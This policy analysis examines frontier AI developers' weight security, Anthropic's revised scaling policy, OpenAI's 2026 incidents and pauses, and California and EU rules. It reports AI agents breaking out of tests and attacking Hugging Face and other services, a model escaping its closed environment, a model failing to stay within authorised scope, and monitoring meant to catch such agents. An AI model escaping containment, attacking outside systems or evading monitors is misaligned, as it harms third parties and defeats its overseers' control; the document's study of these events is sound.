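The last row follows from the others, though it is not in the appendix, and it describes a close race, where release pressure is strongest. Anthropic would have to wait for adequate security if it led by a year, but it could go ahead if a rival were a month behind and there were no evidence about that rival's precautions. The clause also stops applying if the delay uses up the lead.

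A competitor clause depends on information about rivals' security that developers rarely have. According to the appendix, Anthropic will often not know which situation it is in and will have to use its judgement. The second row is especially hard to meet because it requires "strong evidence" about every rival, so one secretive developer is enough to prevent it from applying.

Anthropic has also revised the threshold that triggers these duties. In version 3.4, a model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A model also meets it if AI plausibly doubles the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have before. For example, if models normally become nine times better in a year, by a combined measure of computing power and efficiency, they would become 81 times better in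 a year at the doubled pace.

The July revision added that the second test looks at the actual pace of progress. A model doesn't meet that test if progress would have fallen to half its usual speed without AI and AI kept it steady, even though AI doubled the speed of research. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should mark the start of runaway improvement, and a steady pace is not runaway. A company could therefore depend heavily on AI to do its research, and thus have extremely valuable weights, without triggering its strictest security duties.

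None of this prevents Anthropic from pausing voluntarily. Version 3.1 made that explicit in April 2026, after readers had found the earlier wording unclear.

### Goals in place of commitments

Anthropic now publishes goals with dates and grades its own progress, instead of promising a security level. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026) lists the current goals, and *Previous goals* (Anthropic, 2026) preserves the older wording. The table shows the goals most relevant to security.

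| Goal | Target date | Progress by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Two projects under way by 2 April |
| Explore how research would work under extreme security | 15 May 2026, later moved to 30 September | "Broadly achieved", according to Anthropic |
| Build a way to check that replies come from the intended weights | 30 September 2026 | A prototype is running on the service customers use |
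| Keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for threats | 1 January 2027 | Not yet due |
| Complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Not yet due; Anthropic has added goals for data centres and computing platforms |

Anthropic delayed the second project and moved staff to the broader list of improvements, which it thought would make its systems safer sooner. The delay was reasonable, because fixing many ordinary weaknesses may well protect more against attackers than a prototype of a perfectly secure network would.

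Anthropic's grade of "broadly achieved" for that project was generous, however. The May version of the goal included simulating isolated networks together with "commensurate physical security controls". To its credit, Anthropic disclosed in October that it had concentrated on how much the digital restrictions slowed work and had not focused on the physical controls, but a reader who saw only the grade would miss this.

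The project to check where replies come from addresses sabotage rather than theft. It would detect an intruder who secretly replaced or altered the weights, because the outputs would no longer match, but not a thief who copied the weights without changing them. Anthropic's original list of candidate projects also included a study of confidential computing throughout a model's life, which could do more against theft, but it wasn't one of the two Anthropic chose.

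The draft SL5 standard relies on isolated networks, and Anthropic's view of them seems to have shifted. In May, Anthropic doubted that they were feasible within the next one or two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October, it planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". The two statements may be compatible, because running a finished model in isolation is much easier than moving all research onto an isolated network.

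The dates of the goals are a bigger concern. Anthropic recommends SL4 to the industry for models that can automate the work of large research teams, and it thinks its own models could plausibly do this as soon as early 2027. Its main security goal is due in July 2027, and even then it aims to finish only most of the items on the list. Anthropic hasn't published the list in detail, partly because that would help attackers, so outsiders can't tell how close the finished work would bring it to SL4.

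### Whether one developer should act alone

The reason given for the rewrite is a collective action problem. If Anthropic stopped to improve its safeguards while its rivals carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic would also no longer be able to do safety research on the best models. On this view, a promise to pause even if rivals did not could leave the world less safe.

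This argument is most convincing for misuse of publicly sold products. Someone who wants help making a weapon will use whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards, so one company staying out of the market changes little if rivals sell something equally good.

One developer acting alone can reduce the overall risk of theft, though by much less than all developers acting together. In a hypothetical example, three developers have equally good models, and each has a 10 percent chance per year of having its weights stolen. The chance that at least one model is stolen in a year is about 27 percent. If one developer reduces its own risk to 1 percent, the overall chance falls to about 20 percent. If all three do so, it falls to about 3 percent. These figures assume that thieves who fail at one company don't then put more effort into the others.

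A developer's caution helps more if it has the best model. Stealing a weaker model's weights is then a poor substitute, and the leader's security determines whether the most dangerous weights in the industry are safe. Anthropic's appendix partly reflects this by requiring a delay when the company has a clear lead. But a model can be much better than its rivals at one dangerous task, such as finding software flaws, even if its developer has no significant lead overall.

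A developer can also improve security without pausing training, for example by limiting access to its weights or hiring people to attack its systems. The collective action argument is therefore a better reason for dropping an unconditional pause than for dropping a security level. Anthropic says it put ASL-3, the first of its higher levels, in place at reasonable cost without an agreement among developers.

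Every developer can use the same argument. If each believes it is more careful than its rivals, each has a reason to keep going, and nobody pauses. Anthropic proposes to prevent this with laws, outside bodies that judge every developer's precautions, and its own conditional promises. These could work if developers could prove what they had done, but the policy gives them no way to do so.

Critics of version 3.0 think it removed the part of the policy that mattered. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that Anthropic had almost no meaningful commitments left about releasing models. The company now promises a good argument for safety, but he wrote, "They decide what is a good argument." He is mostly right about release decisions, apart from the situations in Appendix A. But the new policy does require Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six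 months, disclose when it has left something out, and share the full version with at least 200 employees, who could notice if the public account were misleading.

The charge that Anthropic moved its standards once they became inconvenient has some support. It fits May 2025 best, when the company narrowed ASL-3 shortly before using it. It fits the February 2026 rewrite less well, because the ASL-4 requirement had not yet taken effect. Two weeks before that rewrite, Anthropic said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models could replace an entry-level researcher, but that threshold required only a written case about the model's own behaviour and ASL-3 security, which the company said it already had. Anthropic says openly that it changed the policy before reaching the higher levels. This is better than breaking a promise quietly, but the company dropped the promise before anyone could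 see whether it would keep it.

Critics have a strong point about verification. If Anthropic can't check its rivals' security, it will seldom have the evidence that would oblige it to match them. This also weakens its case for carrying on, because it can't be sure those rivals are less careful than it is.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research organisation GovAI, defends part of the change, arguing that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow in practice. That is true of promises that nobody can keep, and a false promise of SL5 would have misled customers and governments, but it doesn't show that a promise of SL4 was impossible to keep. Anthropic credits the old policy with pushing it to build stronger safeguards, which suggests that a binding rule with a penalty had worked. Public goals retain some of that pressure, mainly because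 missing them is embarrassing.

GovAI valued the new Roadmap and Risk Reports but pointed out that they still depend largely on what Anthropic says about itself. It also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments without offering anything in return.

Anthropic has since shown that it will sometimes wait without being sure that its rivals will. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) reported on 30 November that the company had postponed its newest model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Chief executive Dario Amodei said he might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. The delay shows that the company has some freedom to slow down despite competition. However, the company could reverse the delay at any time, and it applied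 to a release, whereas the old policy could have stopped training.

### What developers have reached

Public estimates of actual security are few and old. Lisa Thiergart judged in May 2025 that most developers were between SL2 and SL3, meaning they could probably withstand a skilled individual but not always a criminal syndicate or an insider. Google said that security for Gemini 2.5, a 2025 model, was aligned with SL2. These are an expert's impression and a company's description of its own security, not audits. Both are about a year and a half old. Since then, developers have had time to finish the urgent measures that RAND thought would take a year, and AI has helped attackers improve.

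The non-profit SaferAI rates developers' safety frameworks, but these ratings measure the quality of a document. A developer could score well for clear thresholds and detailed procedures while an old copy of its weights is stored on a badly protected server, and another with excellent security could score poorly because it published little. The ratings are still useful for finding promises that are too vague for anyone to check.

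Anthropic's practice has fallen short of its written standard. Its *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, disclosed that part of the ASL-3 protection against misuse had been missing from the start. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* explains that a setting intended for internal use had switched off the filters for biological weapons, and the records of what they would have caught, on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. The gap lasted 11 months and affected about 50,000 contractors and 133 million exchanges.

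Anthropic later had another model search those exchanges. It flagged 1,197, most of them from Anthropic's own staff or deliberate tests. Reviewers read the remaining 62 and found no clear case of malicious use, so the gap seems to have done little harm. But many of the suppliers who recruited the contractors had no vetting that could stop even an unskilled attacker. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low but not negligible", and said other such problems were now more likely to exist.

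The missing filters concern misuse rather than stolen weights, but the case gives reason for caution about any claim that a developer has met a security standard. Anthropic declared ASL-3 active in May 2025 and published a Risk Report in February 2026 without noticing that the filters were missing. A similar gap in the protection of the weights could be harder to find, because a thief who copied them would leave no chats to search.

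The August report also covers an incident that closely resembles the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview that Bloomberg reported in April. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling suppliers exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models outside their assigned work. The route was open for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks of that time. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip and stopped it within 90 minutes. Anthropic said that nobody had taken weights or customer data or broken into its core networks.

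If the two incidents are the same, this account provides much of the detail that Anthropic had not given in April, although Bloomberg's source described a contractor's genuine login and a guessed address rather than a key obtained through a flaw. In either version, Anthropic responded quickly once it knew about the incident, but it did not find out through its own monitoring.

Outsiders still have little power to check such claims before something goes wrong. Version 2.2 required Anthropic's ASL-3 audits to include break-in attempts by independent experts, but it required the company to share the findings only with its managers. Version 3.4 provides for a yearly outside review of whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not of whether those procedures kept the weights safe. Anthropic must get a full public review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model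 and leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also demand an outside review, but it may be private or cover only part of the report. The first compulsory public review may therefore come only after a model can automate AI research, by which time Anthropic thinks a developer should already have security close to SL4.

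## Evidence on release schedules and security

Outsiders seldom review a developer's security, so most evidence on how release dates affect it comes from employees, reporters and the developers' own announcements. The best evidence would be a record of a specific safeguard that managers dropped or postponed to meet a date, but no developer is known to have published one. The closest is an account of an exchange at OpenAI in 2026, which relies partly on anonymous employees.

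### What employees say

Some OpenAI employees were already complaining about security before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to the Reuters investigation in The Indian Express. Over the years they took their concerns to top managers and the board. Some came away thinking management cared more about keeping pace with competitors such as Google and Anthropic than about security.

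Reuters' five sources are good evidence that employees warned their managers, and OpenAI did not dispute this in its reply. They are weaker evidence of why managers did so little, because employees can be wrong about their managers' reasons. The early date suggests that part of the problem predates today's release pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic kept an open research culture to attract staff and encourage new ideas, so their controls might have been loose even without close rivals.

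In 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote a memo warning that China could infiltrate OpenAI. The memo, which three people described to Reuters, shows that some board members knew of the danger that year. But it was about spies, and nothing reported about it links poor security to release dates. Aschenbrenner made that link in a later essay, *Situational Awareness*, arguing that security measures that slow research by 10 percent could hurt one developer against its rivals, even if the country would gain from every developer adopting them. He also accused most leading American developers of rejecting basic measures that required any sacrifice. His claim deserves more weight than an outsider's because he had worked at one of these developers, but he cited no specific decision to support it.

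Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so tense. This is the plainest statement of the release pressure explanation by anyone who worked at OpenAI. But it is a general opinion about the heads of AI companies, and Reuters does not report that DePue took part in security decisions.

OpenAI told Reuters that it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in security. It said its recent actions showed its security programme "doing its job". OpenAI's own staff found the hidden recorder, which gives that claim some support. But the company gave no budget or staff numbers and did not say whether it had ever postponed a safeguard to meet a release date.

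*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026), a New York Times article, provides more direct testimony. Some months before July 2026, two employees emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees say OpenAI added no safeguards in response. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face.

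This is the only testimony that identifies a safeguard, who turned it down and why. The reporters saw the employees' messages raising concerns, but it is less clear whether the reporters also saw the executives' reply. OpenAI's spokesman said the company took security concerns seriously and recognised "a need to move faster" in improving its practices, but his published comments do not mention the exchange. The executives may have had other reasons, such as believing that the existing monitoring was good enough.

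Monitoring a model during tests mainly guards against what the model might do. It protects the weights only indirectly, for instance if it reveals an intruder using the test system. The exchange is therefore fairly strong evidence that a release date affected one safeguard at OpenAI, but it doesn't show that the date made any model easier to steal.

In a related criticism, three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes (closed environments) in which researchers test new models. They said employees often changed these tools and the changes were not always tested for security. OpenAI says it now reviews the tools regularly. The failure in July involved the same kind of tool, so this criticism matches later events more closely than most of the warnings do. However, the three people did not say that a deadline was the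 reason for the missing reviews.

People who speak to reporters are not a random sample of a company's staff. If five employees of a 5,000-person company tell a reporter that managers neglect security, 50 employees might hold that view, or 2,500 might hold it and almost all be afraid to talk. Readers therefore can't infer much from the number of sources about how common the view is. Former employees may have left because they disagreed with management, and current employees with shares have a reason to keep quiet.

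Security researchers outside the company had similar complaints. Frenkel and colleagues report that OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, first called it "pretty sad" that Hacktron had gone to such lengths to break in, and later apologised. Patrick Wardle of the non-profit Objective-See Foundation said his report of a flaw that exposed users' private chats made no progress until he contacted people he knew at OpenAI. These cases suggest that OpenAI's process for handling reports was badly run, but they are poor evidence about release pressure, because a company with no deadlines could also neglect such reports.

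An older parallel comes from safety testing, which examines a model's behavior rather than its protection against theft. In 2025, The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. An OpenAI manager replied that automation had helped the company strike a good balance. Faster tests can be just as thorough, so the shorter reviews alone don't establish that OpenAI tested less carefully.

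### Engineers and money

In August 2026, a month after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to work on its security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. Thibault Sottiaux, the executive who moved them, oversees product development, so the company probably gave up some product work. How much is unclear, because neither the number of engineers moved nor the length of their assignment is public.

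Anthropic made a similar move in the autumn. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), which summarises a 30 November essay by chief executive Dario Amodei, dozens of engineers who had been making models more capable had already joined teams for compliance, safety, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 other employees were following them. If "dozens" means about 50, that makes at least 150 people, or 5 percent of a company of 3,000. Only some of them will protect weights or research secrets, because the new teams also do other work.

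Both companies moved existing employees to security, so they could have done it earlier. They may have been putting product work first, or they may have made a sensible decision to keep engineers on products until the threat grew. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing whether managers had refused earlier requests for security staff, and why.

OpenAI's older statements are a poor baseline for measuring the change because they do not establish how large its security programme was or how many systems it covered. In March 2025, OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* described a grant programme that had funded 28 outside research projects. That December, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* listed access controls, limits on outgoing data, monitoring and an insider-risk programme. These posts show that OpenAI had a security programme before the summer of 2026, but the controls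 they list could have protected only some of its networks.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, after the incident, puts the computing power needed for the company's new monitoring at about 20 percent of that used to run the models it watches. If those models needed 50,000 chips, monitoring them would take about another 10,000. OpenAI accepted this extra computing requirement while competing with companies that might not have to meet it. Most of the monitoring looks for harmful actions by models, though it also covers unauthorised access and data theft.

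Anthropic's Nasdaq listing on 19 November may eventually produce better figures, since listed companies must publish regular accounts. These would be most useful if they reported security spending separately for each quarter. A warning about theft in a share prospectus is less informative, because companies word such warnings broadly to guard against lawsuits. The share sale raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News, so a shortage of money is unlikely to explain any safeguards Anthropic still lacks.

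### The release of GPT-6 Astra

Release decisions are better documented in public than budgets. OpenAI described the path to GPT-6 Astra in its August post on pacing, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and in *Path to Astra* (2026). Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes the first customers.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Reason it gave |
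|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Stopped internal Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security requirements | Tests could not rule out "critical" cyber capability |
| 18 August | Announced that it had paused some training for two weeks, and kept its largest planned training run on hold | It needed to secure its research systems and extend monitoring |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run | The new requirements were in place |
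| 1 September | Declared that Astra had reached the "critical" level | Further tests and expert assessments |
| 3 September | Began releasing Astra, first to selected organisations | It judged the safeguards sufficient |

The halt on 7 August followed an existing OpenAI rule. The company's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards during development for any model that reaches the critical level, whatever the plans for its release. OpenAI applied this requirement as soon as it could no longer rule out that level. This is good evidence that a security requirement can interrupt work on a company's next flagship model even while the company is competing with other developers.

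The requirement's effect on the release is harder to judge. OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but it has not published the original release date. Astra reached its first customers 27 days after the halt. The delay was about a week if OpenAI had planned to release it in late August, and more than a month if it had planned to release it in July. OpenAI might also have kept the original date and done the security work in the time available.

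The public record does not establish whether OpenAI completed everything it promised. On 7 August it announced stricter controls, including stronger protection and encryption for model weights. On 18 August, 16 days before the release, it said a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold until they met the new standard. Its 1 September post describes tighter isolation, more monitoring and better defences against misuse, but doesn't mention weight protection or encryption. OpenAI may have finished that work without saying so, but the post gives little evidence on whether Astra's weights were safer at release than a month earlier.

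OpenAI might also have announced the security delay partly to impress investors. That gives some reason to doubt its stated motives, but not to doubt that the halt took place, because a company gains little from idle researchers.

### The pauses after the Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra, led OpenAI to impose a separate set of restrictions that overlapped with the work on Astra. Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed its projects one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

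The two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models meant for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also links this pause to the incident, in which the agents broke into four other services. OpenAI's second reason for slowing down was early evidence about Astra's cyber capability. The incident clearly caused the first restrictions, but it was only one cause of the wider slowdown in August.

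OpenAI said meeting the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not quantify the delays. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said researchers had to pause their work until their training runs met the requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. The large run stayed on hold until 28 August, and some smaller experiments were still waiting on 1 September.

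On 20 September, 17 days after Astra's release, a model in training got outside its closed environment, and OpenAI paused frontier training for a second time. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the failure to 2 September, but OpenAI's own statement gives 20 September, which matches an 11-day pause ending on 1 October.

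The two pauses lasted 25 days in total, about a third of the 73 days between 20 July, when OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out the attack, and 1 October. Neither pause stopped all of the company's research, so the share of research lost was smaller. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said pausing its most capable models put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it did not know whether other developers were following comparable standards.

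OpenAI now trains its frontier models without access to the live internet. Models can still learn to browse and use applications in a stored copy of the web, according to OpenAI's statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). Building and updating such a copy takes work, but OpenAI says that models don't need the internet for training or for most tests. OpenAI has also set aside computing power for AI agents that attack its research systems to find weaknesses, which may be a more lasting burden. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI reported that the internet ban was still in force on 18 November and that the new requirements slow releases.

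Disconnecting research systems from the internet also makes it harder for a thief to send stolen weights out, but it doesn't protect the servers that handle customer requests.

The results of OpenAI's tests raise doubts about the restart of its largest run on 28 August. After July, the company had cut many of its research systems' internet connections but kept some for tasks such as keeping records and checking logins. Its agents later found weaknesses in almost every one of the remaining services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. At least some of those weaknesses were probably there at the time of the restart. The company may have been in too much of a hurry to test thoroughly, or it may have tested as well as it then could and learned only later how much its best models could find. OpenAI says it found no route to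 the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

Frenkel and colleagues attribute OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra to security concerns, but Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. That is a problem with the model's behaviour rather than its security. The decision, which became public on 28 September, shows that OpenAI will give up a planned release when a model fails a test of alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developer intends. It doesn't show what the company would do if the model behaved well but its weights were badly protected.

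Anthropic's six-week delay is the only one of these that its developer says was unrelated to an incident. UA.News and InfoCom say it delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, rather than the release of a finished model. Anthropic moved the start from November to January and continued smaller experiments in the meantime. It also began training sensitive models on isolated clusters, partly to make their weights harder to steal.

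The delay has several possible causes and is weak evidence for any one of them, including reduced pressure. Its timing fits the idea that less pressure leads to more security, since Amodei announced it 11 days after the share sale, when the new money made it easier for Anthropic to wait. But the company also had new shareholders who might want faster growth, and it had suffered its own incidents that year. The delay also helped Amodei make a political case, because he announced it in an essay calling for laws to slow the whole industry.

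### Neglect or stronger attackers

The rise in security work after July 2026 has two possible explanations. Developers may have neglected known weaknesses to release models sooner, until an incident made the consequences too serious to ignore. Or their defences may have been reasonable until AI made attackers much more capable. In either case, a developer would spend more on security after an incident.

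A calculation with invented numbers shows how weak a security drive after an incident can be as evidence of neglect. Suppose neglect and stronger attackers are equally likely to be the main explanation. If neglect would lead to a drive 95 percent of the time and stronger attackers would do so 90 percent of the time, seeing one raises the probability of neglect from 50 to about 51 percent. If an exchange like the one with OpenAI's executives would come to light 20 percent of the time when neglect was the main cause and 5 percent of the time when it wasn't, learning of it would raise the probability from 50 to 80 percent. The second result depends on the account being accurate, and in reality both explanations can be partly true.

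Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, favours the explanation that attackers have become stronger. In *The Defender's Window*, he argued that every company has serious flaws hidden in its old software and must now find them before attackers do. Hacktron's cheap and fast break-in supports his view, since an earlier AI model could not produce a working attack on the same flaw. But Brockman is not neutral, since he and Stuckey made many of the day-to-day decisions about security, according to employees who spoke to the New York Times.

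OpenAI's own list of repairs gives mixed evidence on whether release pressure delayed its security work. Its new software for inspecting a model's internal activity as it writes each word fragment responds to a recent problem. Other items, such as reducing employees' standing permissions and separating networks, were ordinary security advice long before 2026. OpenAI's delay in adopting them suggests that it had given them low priority, though a deadline is only one possible reason.

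Frenkel and colleagues note that models from Google, Meta and Anthropic also escaped from tests and attacked outside systems. If poor management at OpenAI were the cause, the other companies should have done better. But these incidents don't settle whether competition or greater capability was responsible, because all four companies were racing each other and had more capable models than a year earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and a critic of the company, said OpenAI had "very bad security" but that other AI companies were not much better.

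A fair comparison would need frontier developers under little competitive pressure, and hardly any exist. Google may come closest, because it earns most of its money from other products. Situational Awareness suggested in 2024 that Google DeepMind might have the best security of any AI developer, but attributed this to Google's existing infrastructure. Even if Google's security is better, the reason could be its long experience of protecting other products. Frontier developers are also too few to separate such causes statistically. The hospital study of competition and data breaches compared about 380 areas, while a study of frontier developers would include perhaps half a dozen companies.

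Public attention is another possible cause. OpenAI announced its next "internal security sprint" after Reuters asked it about the staff warnings. It had probably planned some of the work already, but the questions may have affected the timing or scale. A developer that improves security mainly in response to press attention may neglect weaknesses that outsiders can't see, including most weaknesses in the protection of weights.

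Release pressure probably led OpenAI to reject or postpone some safeguards for testing models. An account of a specific decision supports this and agrees with more general testimony. The same pressure could plausibly have weakened the protection of research secrets, since employees complained about broad access for years and restricting it would have slowed their work. There is no comparable account of a developer giving up a safeguard for weights to meet a release date. None of this evidence shows how much more secure any developer would have been without the race.

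### Records that could settle the question

Developers probably already hold much of the data that would separate the two explanations.

| Record | Expected if release pressure reduces security | Expected if attackers simply became stronger |
|---|---|---|
| When staff found and fixed each serious flaw | Repairs slow down before a release and speed up afterwards | Repair times do not follow the release calendar |
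| Requests to skip a security rule | Managers approve more of them as a release approaches | Approvals do not follow the release calendar |
| Monthly security staff and spending | Growth lags behind the rest of the company until an incident | Growth follows evidence about attackers' abilities |
| Tests of the old defences | Attack tools from 2024 or 2025 would have worked | Only the newest AI models succeed |

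Repair records may be the most useful evidence because they are so numerous. UA.News reports that Anthropic has dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. If the company usually fixed serious ones in 10 days but took 20 in the month before a release, chance would be an unlikely explanation across thousands of cases, even at a single company. A researcher would still have to compare flaws of similar severity, because tests before a release may find flaws that are harder to fix.

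Old defences are harder to test fairly. A developer would have to rebuild its systems as they were before July 2026 and attack them with the tools of that time. If the attack succeeded, the developer could have found the weakness before attackers improved. That would suggest neglect, but only records of managers' decisions could show whether release pressure was the reason.

Unexpected events would give the clearest evidence of whether release pressure weakens security. If a rival releases a strong model without warning, the pressure on other developers rises suddenly while their defences and attackers stay much the same. If managers approve more exceptions to security rules in the following weeks, the pressure is a likely reason. A late delivery of chips reduces the pressure by postponing a release for reasons unrelated to security. If a developer uses the extra weeks to finish safeguards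 it had planned to leave out, it had probably planned to omit them because of the original release date.

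## Laws, audits and state help

Governments can change how much a developer protects its models in four ways. They can make a breach cost the developer more, make its security easier for outsiders to judge, impose the same delay on every rival, or make protection cheaper. The table applies the earlier spending model to three of these, using the same invented numbers. In the model, a theft costs the developer $10 billion and society as a whole $100 billion, and each dollar spent on security also causes delay that costs three dollars.

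| Remedy | Security spending | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| None | $58m | 6.3% |
| The developer pays for all the damage | $400m | 2.0% |
| The same, but courts can trace only one theft in ten | $118m | 4.6% |
| All rivals bear the same delay | $216m | 3.2% |
| Each dollar buys twice as much protection | $62m | 4.5% |
| Equal delay and twice as much protection | $174m | 2.2% |

Making the developer pay addresses the harm to others directly, but loses most of its effect if thefts stay secret. Cheaper protection lowers the risk even though the developer hardly spends more. The table has no row for making security visible because visibility changes little by itself. It helps customers punish weak security, courts trace a theft, and rivals check that all of them are accepting the delay.

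### California's SB 53

California's law relies mainly on transparency. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The security duty applies to frontier model developers that, together with their affiliated companies, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

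These developers must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they stop insiders and outsiders from altering or transferring unreleased weights. The law does not set a required security level or specify which attackers developers must defend against. But a developer must follow the framework it publishes and may not make materially false statements about doing so, so the commitments it voluntarily makes there become legally binding.

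A developer can still rewrite the promise, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. That gives it a reason to promise little in the first place. It may also redact details to protect trade secrets or its own security, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and keep the full version for five years.

The duty to report thefts is narrow. A developer has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about unauthorised access to weights, or their alteration or theft, but only if this results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign state stole a model and quietly used it for research, the developer would not have to report it. On the known facts, the duty also would not cover any of the five intrusions into developers' systems described earlier or the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview.

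SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation. Large developers must give them an anonymous reporting channel and monthly updates on any investigation. According to an analysis published by the California Legislature, amendments removed this protection for contractors. This is a significant gap because contractors were involved in the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview and might notice a weakness before any employee does.

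The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. In the model above, adding $1 million to the cost of a theft would lead a developer to spend about $8,000 more on security. Bad publicity from a lawsuit would probably cost the developer far more than the fine.

An earlier draft of California's law would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The 2030 start would have given the young auditing industry time to grow. The final law only requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028.

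### The EU's code of practice

The EU is more specific about what protection should involve. Its AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out one way to meet those duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

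A developer that signs the code must state which attackers its defences are meant to stop, including outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and "other expected threat actors". The first two groups resemble the attackers that RAND's SL3 is meant to stop, but the code doesn't define their skill or budget. It doesn't list states here, though a leading developer would find it hard to justify leaving them out of its expected threat actors. The table shows some of the measures the code lists.

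| Aim | Measure |
|---|---|
| Account for every copy | A secure register of all devices and places that store weights |
| Stop copying | Alerts when someone copies weights to a device the company doesn't manage |
| Protect weights in storage and in use | Strong encryption, with confidential computing "as appropriate" |
| Limit access | Approval for each person and program, checked at least every six months |
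| Slow a theft | Limits on how fast data can leave through interfaces to the weights |
| Reduce insider risk | Background checks on employees and contractors who might be able to read or change weights |
| Test the defences | Frequent staged break-ins, plus outside reviews if the company lacks the expertise |

Most of these measures would address known weaknesses, such as forgotten copies of the weights. Signatories can substitute others that achieve the same aim, and can phase the measures in as their models become more capable.

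The code covers unauthorised access to models as well as theft, so it is broader than California's weight-security duty. Neither text sets rules for protecting research secrets in general. The background checks would also not cover a contractor who can prompt a restricted model but can't reach its weights or the systems that control access to them.

A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This exemption makes sense because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. But the security chapter gives no test for comparing two models with different strengths. A model might be worse than a downloadable one at most tasks but better at finding software flaws, which is the skill an attacker wants.

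Before selling a model, a signatory must normally give the EU's AI Office a report on it, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The report describes which attackers the developer aims to stop, its defences against them, and how those defences compare with guidance such as RAND's. The regulator can therefore see details that the developer couldn't safely publish.

The rules accommodate release dates by letting a developer submit the full report up to 15 working days late if the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith. The developer must send an interim report at once, but that version doesn't have to describe the developer's security measures. A model could therefore be on sale for three weeks before the regulator learns how its weights are protected.

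Signatories to the EU's code have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. For finding out about thefts, this rule is much more useful than California's, because nobody has to be injured first. It still depends on the developer noticing the breach and judging it serious.

The possible fines are also much larger. The AI Act allows the Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million.

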